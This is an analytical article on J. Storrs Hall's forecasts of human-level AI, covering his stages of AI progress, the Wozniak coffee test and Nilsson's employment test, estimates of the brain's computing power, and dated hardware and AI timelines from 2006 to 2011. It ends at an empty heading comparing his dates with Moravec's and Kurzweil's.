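# J. Storrs Hall's forecasts of human-level AI and the computing power it needs

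## Who is J. Storrs Hall, and what did he mean by human-level AI?

J. Storrs Hall is a computer scientist and nanotechnologist who published forecasts, mostly between 2006 and 2011, of when machines would reach human intelligence and how fast a computer they would need. He worked at Rutgers University from 1977 to 1997, first as a research assistant and programmer and then as a computer architect, and earned his doctorate in computer science there in 1994. His subject was associative processing, the design of machines that find data by its content instead of its address in memory. His best-known idea in nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, is Utility Fog, a swarm of tiny robots that would act together as an intelligent material. He wrote two books on the future of these technologies, *Nanofuture* (2005) and *Beyond AI* (2007), and his terms for the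 stages of AI come from the second. From 2009 to 2010 he was president of the Foresight Institute, a Californian think tank that had promoted nanotechnology since 1986. Its founder, Christine Peterson, said in the institute's *Nanotechnology Public Interest Group Appoints Dr. J. Storrs Hall President* (2009) that his expertise would let it cover a wider range of technologies. Hall wrote a good deal about AI on the institute's blog, including what a machine would have to do to count as human-level.

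In *Beyond AI*, Hall avoided the phrase "human-equivalent", the usual threshold in forecasts of human-level AI, because the AI of the day was already better than people at chess but still worse at reading. With progress that uneven, a machine may never equal people in every ability at the same time. By the time it reads as well as they do, it will be far better than them at something else.

MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), an explainer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, recalls that the mathematician I. J. Good wrote as late as 1976 that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring the field "within an ace" of machine ultra-intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue later beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but could do nothing else. Shortly before he became president, Hall argued that people had been looking at the wrong thing (Hall, in *Foresight — with Peripheral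 Vision*). A good human player has built up the skill by watching, imitating and modelling, whereas programmers worked out the machine's skill and put it in. Hall defines intelligence as the ability to learn and build skills, rather than the possession of them.

### Four stages in place of one level

Chapter 15 of *Beyond AI* describes a sequence of stages rather than a single human level, and Hall named them with Greek prefixes. Hypohuman AI is below the range of human ability. Diahuman AI (*dia* means "through" or "across") is crossing that range. Epihuman AI is just above any individual human, and Hall compared it to about a thousand very bright people working on one project. Hyperhuman AI equals about a thousand epihuman AIs integrated into a single system, and it is as productive as the whole human race. By these comparisons, a million very bright people working as one would match the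 output of the more than six billion people alive in 2007, so the estimate depends heavily on how much integration adds.

Most of what other writers call human-level AI falls in Hall's diahuman phase. People's abilities vary widely, so a steadily improving machine will pass the least able people well before it passes the most able. Hall expected this phase to last a decade or two. A forecast of diahuman AI is therefore a range of years, from entry to exit, and readers need to know which end a single year taken from Hall refers to.

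Hall retold the sequence with mock species names in *More on the AI takeover*, a Foresight Institute blog post. *Robo insectis* covers gadgets with hand-coded skills, such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner and automated call centres. *Robo habilis* could hold down a service job but is "not a rocket scientist". *Robo sapiens* could do anything a human can, including rocket science, and *Robo googolis* is a boxful of the best *Robo sapiens*, wired together and running at accelerated speed. The species don't match the book's stages exactly. Hall put *habilis* and *sapiens* at the two ends of the human range, so both belong to the diahuman phase. He also equated *googolis* with Google, the company and its search engine together, which sounds much more like epihuman AI than a machine that matches all of humanity. The names were a joke, so the book's terms are safer to use when reading his dates.

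Hall placed an AI's ability to learn by itself at the core of the diahuman phase and full autonomy late in it. The requirement for entering the phase is much lower, as he explained in another blog post, the Foresight Institute's *AI*. He divided intelligence into skills, from pouring coffee to integration by parts; meta-skills, such as recognising which skill a situation calls for; and the ability to learn new skills and meta-skills, by imitation or invention. He thought an AI that could learn only by imitation or by being taught, and never did anything original, would already be well into the useful range. Hall conceded that it would have a built-in "glass ceiling" over the kinds of thing it could learn, "but then so do quite a few people."

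### The Wozniak Test and the Nilsson Test

It is hard to tell from outside whether a machine is "learning by itself", and in 2009 Hall took up two tests that are easier to judge. He did so in connection with a workshop that October at the University of Tennessee, where Ben Goertzel, Itamar Arel and other researchers began to draw up a roadmap towards artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Hall credits Goertzel with the term, which distinguishes the field's original ambition from building programs for one task at a time. He used it as a synonym for human-level AI. The participants wanted tasks that a general intelligence could do and a hand-coded program could not. The classic candidate was the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation with a judge. Its critics thought it set the bar too high and measured skill at fooling a judge as well as basic intelligence.

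Hall proposed a test for human-level AI, the Wozniak Test, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar home. He based it on a remark by Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, who had doubted in an interview that any robot would ever do this. MIRI traces the remark to *PC World* of 19 July 2007. Hall set out the rules in the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*. The robot starts at the door of an ordinary house or apartment. The householder has agreed to the experiment but has no other connection with the team and no special knowledge of robots. The robot must knock or ring, explain why it has come, and go in once the householder invites it. Then it must find the kitchen, locate the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, and will have to ask how the householder likes coffee, but nobody may physically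 help it.

Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen requires vision, speech, planning and the handling of unfamiliar pots and cups, and the robots of 2009 fell short at several of these. Hall thought the larger gap was in coordinating such skills. Researchers usually define an AI task and arrange its setting beforehand, but here the robot has to discover what the problems are before it can solve them. Hall argued that the test would be hard to cheat because, although a team could hand-code most of the skills, it would do better to build a coffeemaker into the robot if it wanted only coffee. The only economical way to pass was to build a robot that could learn any household chore of this kind. His human standard was modest, since most ten-year-olds can make coffee, and he guessed that a week of demonstrations and practice in different homes would prepare a child for the great majority of kitchens.

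*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), published in *AI Magazine* with Hall as one of its twelve authors, includes a version of the test among seven scenarios for judging progress. It adds that the robot should cope with having knocked at the wrong door, avoid colliding with pets, and figure out that a drip pot works without its top but a percolator does not. In his blog post, Hall had called the test a *pons asinorum*, the old name for a proposition in Euclid that beginners must get past before they can go on to anything harder. The article makes a stronger claim, presenting the test as the equivalent of a Turing test for AGI with a body. The more modest description in Hall's post fits better with the comparison to a ten-year-old.

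The economic argument also has a weakness, because a team that wanted the prestige of passing might not care what the hand-coding cost. Adams and colleagues acknowledged the general risk that a developer might handle any long list of tasks with many narrow programs and a switch to choose between them. They replied that many of their tasks involve learning and generalisation, so even the narrow programs would have to do a lot of learning.

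In the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, Hall used the name "Nilsson Test" for the "employment test" that Nils Nilsson, a leading figure in AI, had published in 2005. Instead of using the Turing test, Nilsson wanted to measure progress by the fraction of people's paid jobs that machines could perform acceptably. His sample, from an American government job list, ranged from dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide to computer programmer, paralegal and marriage counsellor. He answered the possible objection that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs by saying that humans do all of them, and asking what else human-level AI could mean. Hall pointed out that one entry, "maid and housekeeping cleaner", already includes the whole of the Wozniak Test of coffee-making.

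Nilsson later made the test easier to apply. MIRI reports that he required only the ability to automate a job, whether or not any employer had done so, partly because many present jobs will disappear anyway. He also wanted general-purpose systems that could be taught any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special machine for each. This is close to Hall's view that learning is what counts.

A fraction suits the diahuman phase better than a pass mark, because it can rise year by year as AI crosses the human range. Hall saw another advantage in such tests, which is that they show when AI will have a major economic effect, since a machine that can do people's jobs will have one. But the two tests may give different results. Hall noted in his Foresight Institute post on the takeover that there was a Moore's law for the robot's brain but not for its body, and he imagined a strange period in which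 "beige boxes" had replaced white-collar workers while manual workers were still cheaper than a capable humanoid robot. In that period AI would score well on much of Nilsson's list and might still fail to make the coffee. Hall said he used the coffee test simply to sum up the complexity and adaptability that intelligence requires, and that thinking and learning were the crux. A failure caused by clumsy hands would therefore be weak evidence about whether AI had entered the diahuman phase.

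### Where Hall placed the AI of his own day

In 2007 Hall judged that AI was entering the early diahuman phase. In a later post on how close AI was, written some time after the Tennessee workshop, he called all existing AI "distinctly hypohuman". He did not comment on the change. AI had not become worse, so the most likely explanation is that he was using a stricter standard. He was now measuring AI against whole jobs, and he doubted that any existing robot could come close to passing the coffee test, let alone Nilsson's. His examples were the PR2, from the robotics company Willow Garage, and Mahru-Z, a South Korean robot maid backed by a project of $3 million a year.

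In the same Foresight Institute post, Hall was much more optimistic about methods than about hardware. He believed that researchers already had the techniques for an AI at "the hypo/dia border, equivalent to a dull but functional human". As evidence he cited the table of contents of the leading textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which he found thin only on extracting formal descriptions from unstructured data. He thought the field still needed a huge, coordinated project to combine all those techniques in one system. But AI research was a cottage industry, and he thought nobody would pay for such a project if it produced only the equivalent of a dull human.

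So his two verdicts are closer than the labels make them look. In the later post, Hall still thought the border was within reach and that money and organisation stood in the way. A table of contents is weak evidence for that view. It shows that researchers had methods for many separate skills, but the difficulty Hall had built into the coffee test was getting such skills to work together. Hall coined the word "diahuman", and he still put AI on both sides of the line within a few years, which shows how imprecise the start of the diahuman phase is.

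### Operations per second and the power rating

The speed of a computer is much easier to pin down than its intelligence, and Hall's forecasts combine the two. The unit is the operation per second. An operation is one elementary step; the roboticist Hans Moravec, in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, gives the example of adding two ten-digit numbers. A trillion operations per second, or 10^12, is one teraops. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 teraops, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*

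Because the numbers are so large, Hall worked with their logarithms. A machine's power rating is the exponent of 10 in its operations per second, so one teraops rates 12 and Bostrom's supercomputer about 12.2. In a passage of *Beyond AI* that he reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *HEPP*, Hall rated the Eniac, the room-sized American computer of the 1940s, at 3.7, or about 5,000 instructions per second. A top-end PC of 2007 rated about 11, and a $30 million IBM Blue Gene supercomputer more than 14. Moravec's figures agree with the rating for the PC. He put a few high-end desktop machines at 50,000 million instructions per second, a rating of 10.7.

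Each point on the scale is a factor of ten, so doubling the speed adds only 0.3. The ratings are rough. Hall used instructions, operations and floating-point operations interchangeably, and although these are not quite the same amount of work, the difference hardly matters on a scale this coarse. He also rated the human brain, at anywhere from 11 to 16 depending on whose reasoning he followed. A rating measures only speed. Deep Blue had the equivalent of a 12.5 rating, far above any PC of 2007, but Hall noted that this applied to "only chess".

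Hall used Moore's law to turn ratings into dates. The term originally referred to an observation about the number of transistors on a chip, but Hall used it to mean the steady exponential growth of the computing power that a fixed sum buys. He put the growth at 2.5 points a decade, a factor of about 316, or a doubling roughly every fourteen and a half months. At that rate, the power of a Blue Gene, three points above a top-end PC, would cost as much as the PC after twelve years.

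The result depends heavily on the doubling time, which Bostrom reported had once been two years and had lately fallen to as little as twelve months. Doubling every year gives a thousandfold increase, or three points, in a decade. Doubling every two years takes twenty years to give the same increase, and moves a forecast that Hall would have made for 2019 to 2027.

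## How much computing power did Hall think a human mind needs?

Growth in computing power leads to a date for human-level AI only if one knows how much power is enough, so Hall needed a power rating for the human mind. In *Beyond AI* he worked one out from the parts of the brain. In the passage that the Foresight Institute reprinted, he took the brain to have up to 100 billion neurons, each with up to 10,000 connections and firing up to 100 times a second. Multiplying the three figures gives the number of signals that cross connections each second, and Hall in effect counted each signal as one operation:

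10^11 × 10^4 × 10^2 = 10^17

With power ratings the multiplication becomes an addition, 11 + 4 + 2 = 17.

Hall then subtracted one point, a factor of ten, to reach 16. All three figures were maxima, and he thought that the brain, like any other organ, does not always run at full capacity. He did not calculate the size of the reduction. If each of the three quantities averages half its maximum, their product falls to an eighth, which is nearly a full point. But if each averages a tenth of its maximum, the rating falls to 14, so the 16 is accurate to within a point or two at best.

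The estimate measures the brain's raw computing power, not how well people calculate. Hall rated a person doing arithmetic with pencil and paper at about minus two, or one operation every hundred seconds. He thought this contrast excused the optimism of the early AI researchers. Their computers could easily solve differential equations, so it must have been hard to believe that the same machines lacked the power to play with children's blocks.

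### Three levels of human-equivalent power

A machine might not have to reproduce all those signals to do what a mind does. Hall therefore defined three levels of what he called Human Equivalent Processing Power, or HEPP, and named them after Marvin Minsky (a founder of AI research), Hans Moravec, and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil.

| Level | Rating | Teraops | What Hall took it to assume |
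|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky HEPP | 11 | 0.1 | The computers of 2007 are already fast enough for AI |
| Moravec HEPP | 13.5 | about 32 | Programs do the same jobs as parts of the brain, by more efficient methods |
| Kurzweil HEPP | 16 | 10,000 | Programs simulate the brain at the level of firing neurons |

The levels are 2.5 points apart, the growth Hall expected from Moore's law in ten years, so each step up the table adds a decade. The lower levels require more understanding of the brain. At the Kurzweil level, a programmer could copy the brain's wiring without knowing why it works. Hall called this the conservative baseline, "with every advance made the hard way." At the Moravec level, somebody has to know what a piece of the brain accomplishes and find a way to do it with less computing power.

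The Minsky HEPP of 11 reflects the opinion that speed is not the obstacle to AI and, unlike the other two figures, was not derived from the brain. Minsky kept insisting that existing computers were adequate for AI, so Hall used the rating of a top-end PC, "to keep things simple". A rating set this way depends on the date. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, another founder of the field, held the same view in the early 1970s. AI researchers' computers then ran at about a million operations a second, which would have given a rating of 6. McCarthy thought the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

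### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its function is unusually well understood, and programs for robot vision do similar work, so it provides a rate of exchange between nerve tissue and computer instructions. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, made the conversion in four steps:

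1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling edges or motion in its own small patch of the image.
2. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, a rating of 9.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10^14 instructions a second, a rating of 14.

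Moravec gave the same derivation in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), a draft chapter of his book *Robot*. Most of the uncertainty is in the fourth step, which assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina does. The ratio of brain size to retina size is also imprecise. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. If it were a full square centimetre, the brain would be only 30,000 times as large, and the result would be half a point lower.

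Dividing 10^14 instructions a second among 100 billion neurons gives 1,000 per neuron. Moravec conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. His figure was for very efficient programs that imitate the combined effect of about a thousand neurons at a time. Hall was therefore correct to describe this level as the computing power needed to reproduce what the tissue does by the most efficient method.

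Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power in two ways. First, Deep Blue came close to Kasparov's skill at chess with a thirtieth of that power. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov's brain, which did not evolve for chess, plays it at a thirtieth of its full efficiency. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency, so the check shows only that the estimate isn't absurd. Second, computers have historically had roughly one byte of memory for each instruction per second. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, stores about a byte, Moravec's estimate gives the brain the same ratio. This is a coincidence, but the ratio in computers reflects what buyers find convenient, and Moravec himself listed machines that depart from it.

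The estimate covers running a trained mind, and training one may take much more computing power. Moravec expected that big computers at the factory, perhaps with 1,000 times the power of the one inside a robot, would process the training data and distil the results into efficient programs for the robots to run. If the robot's computer rates 14, the factory's would rate 17. Hall's levels do not separate the power needed for training from the power needed for running.

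### From 13 and 14 to 13.5

Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations a second was his third. He recalls that in the early 1970s he compared the number of switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits, and arrived at about 10^12 operations a second. His colleagues thought even this was horribly pessimistic, since it was a million times what their computers could do. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons, which gave 10^13. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this gave 10^14.

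His short account of the middle figure is incomplete. With the numbers in his 1998 paper, 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, the ratio is only 1,000 and the result is 10^12. He must have used different counts in the earlier book, or allowed for neuron size there too.

Hall averaged the two books' figures, 13 and 14, to get 13.5. These figures are exponents, so averaging them gives the geometric mean of the quantities themselves, which is the square root of 10^13 × 10^14, or about 3.2 × 10^13 (32 teraops). An ordinary average of the quantities would have been 55 teraops, a rating of 13.7, which is close to 13.5 on so coarse a scale.

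Hall's reason for averaging at all is less convincing. He appealed again to the idea that the brain does not run at full capacity most of the time. But Moravec's two figures are an old estimate and its replacement, not a peak and a typical load. Moravec had given a reason for the change, so the average goes halfway back to a number he had abandoned. Hall's reasoning has some merit, because the retina works constantly while the eyes are open, and scaling up from it may overstate the load on tissue that is often idle. That would justify some reduction from 14, though not any particular one. At Hall's rate of growth, half a point equals two years.

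### Did Kurzweil count neurons?

Hall wrote that Kurzweil's estimates rested on "the notion that neuron-level simulation will be needed". This misdescribes the method in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the book that Hall had cited for Kurzweil's estimate in 2006. There Kurzweil worked much as Moravec had. He took computer models that reproduced the function of particular regions and scaled each of them up to a whole brain:

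- **The retina.** Kurzweil used Moravec's billion instructions a second, but scaled by weight. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the 0.02 grams of neurons that process the image, which gives about 10^14.
- **Hearing.** Lloyd Watts and his colleagues had modelled the regions that work out where a sound comes from, and Watts estimated that this takes 10^11 calculations a second at human level. The regions hold at least a thousandth of the brain's neurons, which again gives about 10^14.
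- **The cerebellum.** A simulation at the University of Texas reproduced the function of 10,000 neurons with 10^8 calculations a second, or 10,000 for each neuron. For 10^11 neurons that makes 10^15.

The results ran from 10^14 to 10^15. Kurzweil then adopted 10^16 as a more conservative figure, because reverse engineering of the brain was at an early stage. His figure is therefore an estimate of Moravec's kind, raised by a factor of 10 to 100 as a safety margin. He thought functional simulation at this level would be enough for human pattern recognition, intellect and emotional intelligence.

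Kurzweil separately calculated the computing power needed to simulate neurons, because copying a particular person's mind into a machine, with its memories and personality, might require that much detail. He estimated 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each and a reset time of five milliseconds, or about 10^16 events a second. Each event would take about 1,000 calculations to capture the complex interactions inside the neurons, for a total of 10^19 calculations a second. A level for neuron-by-neuron copying based on these figures would rate 19, three points above the level Hall named after Kurzweil.

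Hall's description does fit an earlier work, Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second in each connection. The result was 2 × 10^16, a rating of 16.3. Hall's calculation in *Beyond AI* is almost the same. He allowed ten times as many connections and half as many firings, then divided by ten because the brain is not always busy, so the two ratings are within a third of a point of each other. Hall had reviewed one of Kurzweil's earlier books and may have had the older method in mind.

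The mistake barely affects Hall's figure of 16, which he also supported with his own neuron count, but it does affect his explanation of the gap between the two estimates. In *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*, Hall (2006) noted that Kurzweil's 10,000 teraops was a hundred to a thousand times more than Moravec's figure. He called the two consistent, on the grounds that Moravec was modelling cognitive functions at a high level with whatever algorithms worked, while Kurzweil was simulating the brain in more detail. But in Kurzweil's 2005 book, both estimates come from modelling functions, and one of Kurzweil's three starting points was Moravec's own retina estimate. Most of the gap comes from the margin Kurzweil added for caution. Without it, his reasoning gives 14 or 15, close to Moravec's figure.

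### Why Hall preferred Moravec's level

In that 2006 article, Hall gave only a range for human-equivalent computing power, from 10 to 10,000 teraops, or ratings of 13 to 16. Three years later, in the Foresight Institute post, he called a Moravec-scale machine "my own best guess at what it would take". He added that, at least in terms of raw speed, he would be happy to try to build an AI on the home-made supercomputers of the day. He gave no argument for this estimate in the post, but his 2006 articles contain one.

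Hall wrote that cognitive scientists had drawn diagrams of several of the brain's functional blocks, such as the pathways for sight and hearing, and had built working computer models of them. He thought the whole brain had only a few hundred such blocks. A programmer who knows what a block does can write a program to do it without reproducing its neurons.

In *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?* (The Futurist, 2006), a reply to Kurzweil, Hall argued that AI built in this way would arrive well before scanners could map the brain neuron by neuron. Both men expected such scanning in the 2020s. If Hall is right, the computing power needed to simulate neurons hardly matters to a forecast of the first human-level AI, because somebody will already have built one that needs less. By most estimates, Hall wrote, the hardware for this kind of AI already existed, though it was still expensive. He had been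 pressing Kurzweil for some time to be less conservative, and Kurzweil once told him that no other reviewer of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had found it too conservative.

The argument is stronger for the senses than for thought. Hall's examples of blocks that scientists had modelled were pathways for sight and hearing, and Moravec's retina is another sensory example. Hall thought learning new skills was the crux of intelligence, but he named no working model of a block that did that. Without one, nobody could know whether an efficient substitute would reduce the computing power needed by a factor of a thousand or not at all.

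Hall was optimistic about AI before he published any of these figures. Hall (2005), *Nanofuture*, has a chapter titled "Artificial intelligence: closer than you may think". The blogger Peter (2005) reviewed the book and thought it well informed about molecular engineering, but found this chapter disappointing because it implied that the main risks of AI were to the human ego. Peter mentions no estimate of the brain's computing power and no date for AI, so it is unclear whether the chapter gives either.

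### The first versions would need more

Hall's lower figures assume software that its makers completely understand and have highly optimised. In *Self-improving AI*, a paper based on a chapter of *Beyond AI*, Hall (2007) wrote that such a mature AI might run the equivalent of a human in real time on 10 to 100 teraops, or 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second. These are the same two exponents, 13 and 14, that he averaged for the Moravec HEPP. He expected early versions of the software to be incomplete and full of bugs, and to need more computing power.

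He did not estimate how much more they would need, but his remarks in *Beyond AI* suggest that it could be a lot. Hall complained that decades of slow computers had taught researchers to favour fast algorithms, and that they had wasted a huge amount of effort on optimising too early. He thought they should optimise a general intelligence only once somebody had one that worked. A first human-level AI built on this advice would be deliberately inefficient. Moravec described a similar inefficiency in hardware. He wrote that a general-purpose computer may use ten or more times the resources of one specialised for a task, but that researchers need it because their tasks keep changing.

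So 13.5 is a reasonable guess at what human-level AI will eventually need, but too low for the first one. If the Kurzweil level is what it takes to do everything without shortcuts, the first working AI should fall between 14 and 16, a wide range equal to eight years of growth at Hall's rate.

The words "in real time" also matter, because a HEPP is the power a machine needs to keep up with a person. Hall distinguished a machine's speed from the limits of what it can learn, and noted that a difference in speed between two computers does not imply a difference in what they can ultimately do. By this reasoning, a machine with too little power but enough memory would still run the program, only more slowly. With a tenth of the power, it would take ten days to do a day's thinking. A patient researcher could therefore use much less than a HEPP to test whether an AI program worked.

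The same paper contains two comparisons that are hard to reconcile. Hall estimated that only the world's top ten or so supercomputers could run a human-level AI, and that Blue Gene, working on nothing else, "would only approximate a normal human intelligence". Two paragraphs later he wrote that humans have "the processing power of a thousand supercomputers" and still take years to grow up, and about another decade to become expert in a field. Taken literally, the second passage gives Blue Gene a thousandth of a person's processing power, although the first treats it as equal to one person.

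Hall did not explain why he wrote of a thousand supercomputers but also matched Blue Gene to one person, though his ratings suggest a reason. He rated Blue Gene at a little over 14, so a thousand such machines would rate a little over 17, about the same as his neuron sum before he cut it to 16. He may have reached the larger figure by counting every signal in the brain, and the smaller one by counting only the work an efficient program would have to do. The difference of three points, a factor of a thousand, would then be the reduction he expected from good software. Nobody had written that software in 2007, and without it Blue Gene would have needed nearly three years to do the processing a human brain does in a day.

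## When did Hall expect diahuman and hyperhuman AI?

Hall dated the hardware for human-level AI much more precisely than the AI itself. In 2007 he expected a $1,000 computer to reach Moravec's level around 2020 and Kurzweil's in the late 2020s. His forecasts for working AI became later over time. In 2006 he thought a program that learns for itself could easily appear within ten years, but in 2011 he set out a sequence in which AI scientists and engineers arrive between the early 2020s and about 2040. He is not known to have given a calendar date for hyperhuman AI, though his growth rates imply one.

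### 2006: the hardware first

In *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*, Hall listed the computing power that two budgets would buy:

| Year | Teraops for $1,000 | Teraops for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 2010 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 2020 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2030 | 1,000,000 | not given |

Hall estimated at the time that a human mind would take 10 to 10,000 teraops. If we interpolate between the table's rows, $1,000 would buy 10 teraops in about 2013 and 10,000 in about 2023. Hall therefore expected AI built from efficient algorithms to become viable in the 2010s, and a brute-force version that simulates the brain in more detail to follow in the 2020s.

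A budget of $1 million brings both dates forward by ten years. Hall thought a corporation would pay at least that much for a good decision-maker, and that strong AI would most likely appear first in corporate management. At that price, the hardware for the efficient kind of AI already existed, and Hall wrote that "we only need to know how to program it."

Hall believed that existing techniques could make a program expert in any well-defined field. The main difficulty was that nobody had a program that could learn and extend itself. In The Futurist, he wrote that the necessary breakthroughs could easily happen in the next decade, one or two decades before Kurzweil predicted. Kurzweil was relying on detailed brain scans, but Hall thought programmers could start sooner. Functional MRI, which shows the brain regions active during a task, was already giving researchers a rough block diagram of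 the brain.

Hall had little support for his ten-year figure. He argued that failing to predict breakthroughs is as much a mistake as predicting them, and recalled that most scientists still thought powered flight was impossible for about four years after the Wright brothers flew. The example shows that experts can overlook a breakthrough, but it is no reason to expect one in a particular decade.

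### 2007: the sum behind 2020 and the late 2020s

In *Beyond AI*, Hall started from a top-end PC with a rating of 11 and added 2.5 points a decade. Applied to his two main levels, this gives:

- **Moravec level:** 13.5 − 11 = 2.5 points, which takes ten years and gives 2017.
- **Kurzweil level:** 16 − 11 = 5 points, which takes twenty years and gives 2027.

Hall expected Kurzweil-level machines in "the late 2020s", and noted that Kurzweil had consistently predicted truly human-level machines for 2029. In the 2009 Foresight Institute post, Hall recalled that he had predicted $1,000 Moravec-level machines for around 2020, about three years later than the calculation gives. This may be partly because the calculation starts from a top-end 2007 PC, which cost more than $1,000.

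The 2006 table is based on faster growth of a thousandfold, or three points, a decade. Its rating for 2007 is nearly the same, at 11.1, but it reaches 13.5 in 2015 and 16 in 2023. The difference of half a point a decade moves the Kurzweil-level date by four years.

These are dates for what Hall called "cheap human-level computation", not for AI. We have to infer a date for AI from his remarks about the diahuman phase. If AI was entering that phase in 2007 and would take a decade or two to get through it, it would pass the most able people between 2017 and 2027. This range matches the two hardware dates, which is consistent with Hall expecting software to keep pace with computers.

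### What Hall expected by 2020

Around the end of 2008, Hall went "out on a limb" and told Foresight's members that he expected "the loop to close" in AI in the next decade, and in nanotechnology in the decade after that. He meant that the technology would start helping to build its own next generation. A GPS unit could plan routes and understand a few spoken commands, but it couldn't help anyone build the next AI device. Once the loop closed, he expected virtually everything to start changing at the speed of Moore's law.

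Hall was more cautious about the economics. In the Foresight Institute post on how close AI was, he thought one rack of servers filled with graphics processors could run his "dull but functional human", but that such a rack was not yet worth building. He expected hardware to get cheaper and software more sophisticated, and wrote that "quite possibly by 2020 the economics will look different." He thought AI would take off only then. He expected robots to become usable in about ten years and skilful in about twenty.

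In a follow-up on the Foresight Institute blog, Hall made three forecasts for 2020:

- There would be no superintelligent AI.
- There would not even be an AI that could educate itself by reading Wikipedia.
- There was at least a 50% chance of AIs that could learn something from a combination of imitation and careful verbal coaching.

The third was the one that mattered for the diahuman phase, because Hall considered imitation the key to moving up from its lower border. He guessed that researchers could already build a machine that would watch someone sweep a room and repeat much the same strokes there, though it would fail if anyone moved the furniture. He wanted an AI that could watch a lot of sweeping and work out how to sweep a room it had never seen, with no prior programming about sweeping.

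A reader, Alex Kilpatrick, objected that AI was nothing but clever programming, and that its programs failed at the edges of the narrow domains they were made for. Hall strongly agreed, but said that a few researchers were working on general learning. He thought the rate of progress would depend mainly on how much of the clever programming went into core learning rather than applications. His forecasts for 2020 therefore depended on a choice by researchers and their funders that could not be predicted from hardware trends.

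They are also hard to reconcile with his expectation that the loop would close. An AI could conceivably contribute to AI research without being able to learn from an encyclopedia, but that would be odd. Hall may have become less optimistic in the year or so between the two statements.

Hall also used round dates in the Foresight Institute's *Early Retirement* (2009), but as an illustration rather than a forecast. He wrote that even if a human-level AI cost $1 million "in, say, 2020", it would cost $1,000 in 2030 and $1 in 2040, give or take a decade. He was arguing that people would soon be unable to live by working and would need capital.

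### 2011: a revision of Solomonoff's timescale

Hall's most detailed forecast revises one by Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched AI as a field. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) lists milestones that include a general theory of problem solving, followed by a machine that could usefully work on improving itself and one that could read almost any English text. The later milestones are a machine with nearly human problem-solving ability in its own fields, then one as capable as the whole computer science community, and finally one many times more capable.

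Solomonoff thought the general theory would most likely take 2 to 25 years. Adding the intervals he gave for the later milestones puts the human-level machine between about 1995 and the early 2020s, and the last milestone between about 2016 and 2044.

Hall (2013), in *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI*, reviewed these milestones with 25 more years of experience. He presented the paper in Melbourne in late 2011, and it appears in the conference volume, Dowe (2013), *Algorithmic Probability and Friends*. Hall moved the general theory towards the end of the sequence, because engineers had built steam engines for a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the basic principles of thermodynamics. He also merged learning and reading into one milestone, since people get most of what they know from other people and from books. His revised sequence runs roughly as follows:

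1. A program learns from the whole body of human-readable information. This "might well happen in the coming decade", but the 2020s would not be too surprising.
2. Convincing evidence that such programs are productive draws capital into AI, as happened with the internet in the 1990s.
3. "Within a decade", programs are productive scientists, engineers, doctors, lawyers and accountants.
4. By 2030 or so, manufacturing becomes capable of expanding at rates like those of Moore's law.
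5. AI inventors and designers find something useful to do with that capacity, and the whole economy starts to grow by 70% to 100% a year.

Hall thought the economic shift would take about a decade and would probably fall "somewhere in the 30s or 40s".

Other writers have attributed a much bolder prediction to Hall, based on his third step. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, cite his conference paper and give as an example of a timeline forecast that "within a decade, AIs will be replacing scientists and other thinking professions". Read on its own, this means by 2021. In Hall's sequence, however, the decade starts after programs that learn from text have arrived and capital has flowed into AI. If those steps were complete in the early 2020s, the professional AIs would arrive by the early 2030s, and if they took until 2030, by about 2040. Counting from 2011 would also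 make little sense, because AI scientists might then arrive before the programs they were supposed to grow out of. Hall also did not write that the AIs would replace anyone. He expected investment in them to be proportional to the demand for each profession.

The paper also contains a new hardware forecast. Hall fitted a curve to prices Kurzweil had collected and to machines he had built himself, and put the power needed for a human-level AI "very roughly" at 100 teraops, a rating of 14. He expected this much power to cost $1 million in 2013, about the value he placed on a human engineer, and $1,000 in 2026. That is a thousandfold fall in 13 years, or 2.3 points a decade. On his 2006 table, $1,000 would have bought the same power by about 2017, so the new forecast put the date nine years later than the one he had made five years before.

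### Hall's dates beside Moravec's and Kurzweil's

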